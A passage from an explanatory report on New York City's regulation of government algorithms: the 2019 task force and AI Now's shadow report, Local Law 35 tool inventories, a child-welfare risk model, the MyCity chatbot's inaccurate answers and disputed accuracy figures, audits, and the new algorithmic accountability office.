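| Finding disproportionate effects | Compare outcomes and errors across groups, starting with the highest-priority systems | How large a difference is too large |
| Dealing with harm | Have officials meet and draw up a plan when an assessment finds a problem | What the harmed person receives |
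| Informing the public | Have agencies report on their systems and publish what the law allows | Which facts agencies must disclose |
| Archiving | Keep old versions of published reports and advise agencies on retaining data | Whether archiving the systems themselves is feasible |

The task force answered the question about criteria most fully, since it at least named the traits that matter. Its answer on archiving was the least complete, because under the law it had to say whether an archive was feasible, and it replied with further questions about which parts to keep, for how long and at what cost.

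A case from 2019 shows a gap in the task force's proposals on explanation. An error in the school matching process sent false rejections to 144 students whom a sought-after high school had accepted. AI Now pointed out that families could appeal a placement only on set grounds, such as medical hardship, not because the system had made a mistake. Under the proposals, a parent could have asked a question through the portal, but the education department would not have had to add grounds for appeal.

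The report explains that it is general because members disagreed over whether the new office should have enforcement powers and how much detail agencies should report. The task force included only what everyone could accept, and it acknowledges that this sometimes meant choosing a vaguer recommendation over a more specific one. Most members agreed that companies' proprietary restrictions kept important information from the public, but they left the matter for later review.

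### The shadow report

AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes* on 4 December 2019, with endorsements from more than 20 organizations. Its contributors did not wait for the official report, so they criticize the process rather than the final text. They fault the city for withholding information, starting public meetings late and advertising them badly. They also describe the coalition's letter of August 2018 as a wasted opportunity. It offered draft recommendations on every subject in the law and suggested more than 127 experts and groups to consult, but the chairs thanked the coalition and never followed up.

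Its proposals are much more specific than the task force's. Agencies would have to explain a decision within 20 days, or within five business days if it concerned something critical such as public benefits. Contracts would require vendors to document their data, their bias tests and how their systems reach a result. If a system caused harm, the agency would have to stop using it immediately where a comparable manual process existed, and otherwise redesign it with the people affected.

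The contributors also suggest a numerical test for disproportionate effects, although the wording is unclear. An agency would have to justify a system publicly if its rate for a protected group "varies by four-fifths or more". The four-fifths rule in American employment law applies when a group's success rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a program approves 50 of every 100 applicants from one group and 35 of every 100 from another, the second rate is 70 percent of the first, and the program fails that test. Read literally, the shadow report would not require the agency to justify the program until the second group's approvals fell to 10 in 100.

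The contributors returned to Vacca's original idea on source code. PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019) describes their proposal that agencies publish all source code with plain-language explanations and send printed copies to public libraries. The official report contains no such recommendation. In an article by the news site CityLab that Nextgov republished, Richardson also said the city should use its purchasing power to buy only from firms willing to disclose how their technology works. Powles had argued the same two years earlier.

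### The city's defense and its critics

The chairs' main defense was that nobody had done this before. Members from law, computing and government first had to learn one another's vocabulary. Some members also worried that very detailed rules would suggest more certainty than the task force had and would soon be out of date. Laura Feyer, a City Hall spokeswoman, said the report "reflected overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations", according to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses Algorithms* (2019).

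Whittaker told WNYC that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". Cahn compared it to a college paper finished the night before the deadline and counted only eight pages of recommendations. A city spokesman answered that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and other events and had misrepresented the process. His low attendance is a reason to be cautious about his account of the meetings, but Stoyanovich and Barocas, who were full members, made the same complaint about missing information. Richardson feared that other governments would conclude from New York's example that they didn't need to do anything.

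Feyer's claim of consensus is accurate in a limited sense, since the task force left out what members could not agree on. Whittaker's criticism is also largely fair, since much of the report consists of the general advice that Haven and Selbst had predicted, including testing for bias. But the lack of examples does not fully explain why the advice was so general, because the coalition had proposed deadlines, contract terms and a numerical test in August 2018 without seeing any more of the city's systems than the task force had. The need for consensus with city officials, who would have had to follow such rules, probably did as much to make the report vague.

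### What Powles had foreseen

Powles's first objection, that the task force could not compel agencies to disclose anything, proved right within 16 months. Stoyanovich and Barocas eventually asked the Council for that power. The mayor could have made up for its absence by ordering his agencies to cooperate, but the chair he had appointed told the Council that there would be no list. Events supported her warning about vendors less clearly. Proprietary information was one of the grounds for withholding examples, but in April 2019 the city relied on privacy and security.

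Powles had not foreseen the fight over definitions, which took months and gave officials another reason not to identify any systems, or how far the mayor's staff would control the task force from within. Her objection assumed that a panel of advisers would face reluctant agencies, but city officials chaired the panel, set its agenda and held nearly half its seats, and the mayor's office drafted its report. A legal power to demand information might have achieved little if only the chairs could use it. The two members had asked the Council to give that power to the members themselves.

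## New York City's algorithm rules since the task force

De Blasio's Executive Order 50 of November 2019 created a single algorithms management and policy officer instead of the permanent office the task force had recommended. Mayor Eric Adams cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

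The yearly list of the city's algorithmic tools outlasted the officer. The task force had never received such a list, but the city has had to publish one since 2020, according to City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). Local Law 35 of 2022 added this requirement to the city's code, so a new mayor cannot remove it by order.

### What agencies must report

Local Law 35 covers "algorithmic tools", a narrower term than the automated decision systems of Local Law 49. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the list for 2025, divides the definition into three criteria, and an agency has to report a tool only if it meets all of them: the tool must use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method of analyzing data; it must make policy decisions or help someone make them; and those decisions must materially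 affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

The officials who had warned the task force about regulating spreadsheets largely got their way. The law excludes calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets and tools for internal matters such as ordering office supplies, according to the text reprinted in *Int. No. 199*, a later bill by Gutiérrez, Hanif and colleagues to amend it. A spreadsheet that a caseworker uses to add up points and end a family's benefits would probably be exempt, since it involves no machine learning. The exclusion also requires that the tool not materially affect the public, but it is unclear whether this condition applies to spreadsheets.

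For each tool, an agency must give:

- its name and a brief description
- the agency's purpose in using it
- the type of data it collects or analyzes, and their source
- how the agency uses the results
- whether a vendor helped develop or run it, what the vendor did and, "when feasible", the vendor's name
- the month and year when the agency began using it, if known.

Agencies report by 31 December, and the city publishes the combined list by the end of March. An agency must withhold anything whose disclosure would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation. Unlike Local Law 49, the provision has no separate exemption for proprietary information, although an agency might argue that trade secret law forbids a disclosure. The six items reveal little that a vendor would want to keep secret, since they do not include source code, error rates or tests for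 bias. Powles complained that nobody could find out what the city spent on algorithms, and the list does not fix this because it leaves out prices.

### The growth of the list

New York is one of the few cities that publish such a list, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). New York's list has nearly tripled in length since 2022.

| Year | Tools | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
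| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Some of this growth comes from better reporting. Twelve agencies took part for the first time in 2024, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025). The office also told agencies that year to count tools that create or edit information for the public. In 2025, 58 agencies took part, and 39 of them reported no tools.

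The number of tools reported is a poor measure of their power over residents. The health department reported the most in 2025, with 17, while the police department reported three. The health department's entries for the previous year include software that helps identify COVID-19 variants in wastewater.

### A child welfare tool

The first entry in the 2025 list is the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol, which the Administration for Children's Services has used since May 2018. The agency conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit has time to review about 3,000 of them, or 6 percent. On the tenth day of an investigation, the program estimates how likely each child is to suffer "severe harm", meaning a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Each case takes the score of its highest-scoring child, and the unit reviews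 the cases with the highest scores. When the unit finds gaps in the work, it follows up with the field office.

A parent under investigation can learn from this entry that the agency uses no vendor for the program and trained it on about 815,000 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022. The agency used only its own records, such as those of earlier investigations and time in foster care. It uses the scores only to select cases for review, and neither the reviewers nor the investigators see them. Because each case takes the highest score among its children, families with more children have more chances of a high score, an effect the entry does not mention.

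The parent does not learn how much each fact counts, how often the predictions are wrong, or whether the program ranks black families above white families with similar histories. The entry does not list neighborhood or family size, which correlate with socioeconomic status, but City & State reported that the agency's algorithm for finding children at risk of violence, apparently this one, uses both.

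Vacca's 2017 draft would have filled part of this gap, if its terms covered selecting cases for review. The source code would probably have shown whether neighborhood was an input, and a parent could have used the self-testing clause to check whether a different neighborhood changed the score. But the draft did not require a description of the tool's purpose or data, and the code might not have included the program's weights.

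Local Law 35 is closer to the compromise Powles and her colleagues proposed in 2017, but it is a limited version, because the number and dates of the old cases do not show whether investigators treated those families fairly.

### Who checks the reports

At a Council hearing on 28 October 2024, Jennifer Gutiérrez, chair of the technology committee, asked how OTI made sure that agencies disclosed everything. Alex Foard of OTI replied that his office advises agencies, discusses their submissions with them and asks them to certify that they have complied. "We accept that certification," he said, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*. The site's summary adds that OTI has no mechanism to verify every submission independently. Foard did not use those words, but he named no such mechanism when Gutiérrez pressed him.

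Gutiérrez had in mind a tool that state auditors had described, which was connected with the Department of Buildings and identifies defects in façades. The department had reported no tools for 2023. Foard could not explain the omission and said the decision was the department's, but he was willing to follow up. The department also reported no tools for 2024 or 2025. The façade tool may have failed one of the three criteria, but residents cannot tell from a zero on the list whether an agency has no tools or has decided that its tools do not meet them.

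Local Law 35 meets part of Powles's objection about disclosure by legally requiring it. But each agency decides which of its tools must be disclosed, and the provision sets no penalty for leaving one out.

### The MyCity chatbot

Powles's warning about vendors' claims to secrecy seemed to come true with a chatbot that OTI launched in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions. The chatbot was part of MyCity, the city's online services portal, and used Microsoft's Azure AI technology. Brennan (2024) told the Council, in testimony for the AI Now Institute titled *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, that when the city tried to understand the chatbot's training data, Microsoft claimed the data were "proprietary to the vendor".

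The evidence that Microsoft refused is weaker than this suggests, because Brennan's footnote cites OTI's own list of algorithmic tools, not a statement by the company. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) does not show whether Microsoft refused, because its findings on the chatbot concern the accuracy of the answers. If Microsoft did refuse, it made the kind of claim Powles had predicted. But OTI may simply have entered the phrase in its list, in which case the city accepted the secrecy without contesting it, which is what Powles had criticized it for.

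The 2024 list contains a similar case with much lower stakes. The Commission on Racial Equity used Adobe Express to make images for social media, and its entry lists the training data as "proprietary to Adobe Creative Cloud" and the vendor's name as "N/A".

Other vendors were more open. Acuvate built a program that judges whether residents' videos show vehicles idling illegally. According to the entry, the program was trained on earlier videos and staff decisions about them. HLN Consulting maintains the city's version of ChoiceMaker, an open-source program that finds duplicate immunization records. HLN's example shows that some firms will work with open code, but it does not disprove City Hall's 2017 warning that others would refuse.

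Outsiders could find the chatbot's faults without seeing its training data. One user got the answer that an employer could legally fire a worker for filing a sexual harassment complaint. When the comptroller's auditors asked the same question about business trash twice, they first got a response that the chatbot had no information, and then a detailed answer.

OTI maintained that more than 95 percent of the chatbot's responses were accurate. The auditors objected that OTI had counted only the prompts it recorded, not all the questions users asked. They divided the number of accurate responses by the total number of questions, which gave rates from 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025.

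The two sides also disagreed about complaints. In July and August 2025, 50 of the 70 users who gave feedback were dissatisfied, which is 71 percent of those users but about 2 percent of the more than 2,200 questions asked. Neither figure measures satisfaction well, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to give feedback and those who gave none were not necessarily satisfied.

The chatbot case also showed that self-testing can work in some cases, despite the doubts Powles and her colleagues had about it. A handful of queries exposed wrong legal advice, because anyone can compare an answer with the law. The same check isn't possible for a family's risk score, which has no published right answer.

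In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end the "unusable" chatbot, partly to help close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### What the city asks of its vendors

In 2024 Brennan was still asking the city to use its buying power as Powles had proposed, urging agencies not to buy systems shielded from independent review by trade secrecy. She also said the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not in the public record, so residents cannot check whether it requires systems to be open to such review.

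The New York City Comptroller's auditors found a more basic problem with the contracts for the MyCity portal, on which OTI had spent more than $100 million through more than 120 agreements. OTI had paid one company, Innovative Business Concepts, $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, project plans and cost estimates, but could not show that the company had delivered them. OTI said it had held its vendors accountable, and it rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. If the auditors are right, a contract clause on openness would achieve little unless the city also enforced it.

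Local Law 193 of 2025 may lead to a general rule. It requires a new city office to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public (New York City Council, 2025). Another Council announcement, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025), says the standards will cover transparency and independent evaluation. The office still has to write the standards, which could include the contract terms Powles wanted.

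### The state comptroller's audits

State comptroller Tom DiNapoli's first audit of the city's use of AI covered the police, education, buildings and children's services agencies from January 2019 to November 2022. The auditors found that the city had no "effective AI governance framework", as City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reported. Agencies had to report certain kinds of AI each year, but no citywide rules governed how they used it. DiNapoli recommended that the city adopt a unified framework and identify and fill the gaps in its policies.

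The Adams administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals in October 2023. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) later told City & State that it had "addressed" 35 of them, but did not make clear how many it had completed. In October 2025, OTI expected to publish new or updated policies "imminently", according to its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025).

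DiNapoli's follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found that OTI had only "partially implemented" all three recommendations. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun developing a process for assessing risks. But Smart Cities Dive reported that, as of April, the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools, its procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and OTI still relied on agencies to report their own tools. DiNapoli said the city lacked a complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

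Ray Legendre, a spokesman for OTI, replied that the office was reviewing the recommendations and that its latest list had a record number of tools. His reply does not address the criticism, because the list could have a record number of tools and still be incomplete.

### The office of algorithmic accountability

Gutiérrez introduced Int. 199, the bill for a permanent oversight office, in February 2024. OTI opposed it at the October hearing. Foard said the bill "may unintentionally dismantle the work we are doing" and would take over some of the human rights commission's duties, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). The Council passed an amended version 48–0 on 25 November 2025, along with two related bills. All three became law, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists Int. 199 as Local Law 188. The other two are Local Law 193, on standards, and Local Law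 195, which requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) summarizes the office's powers. It analyzes agencies' tools, assesses the risks of new ones before agencies deploy them, and takes questions and complaints from the public. It can also take "corrective action" over the city's use of a tool, and it must report a summary of its assessments to the mayor and the Council. The Council expected the office to take over the Local Law 35 reports as well.

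The original bill from Gutiérrez and colleagues was weaker. It would have let the office's director investigate and recommend, but not take corrective action, and it limited complaints to potentially unlawful discrimination. The summary of the final version refers to complaints about the city's use of algorithmic tools in general. Under that wording, a resident who lost benefits because of a coding error could complain even if the error affected every group equally. Local Law 49's provision on harm would not have covered that case.

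It is less clear whether the office can demand information that an agency or vendor wants to withhold. The original bill let it analyze tools "provided to the office by an agency", and the summary of the final version mentions no power to compel disclosure. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project objected that the bills did not specify criteria for audits. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, asked whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough to let them test low-risk tools.

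The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. City Hall said in July that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing further by the end of August, Route Fifty reported.
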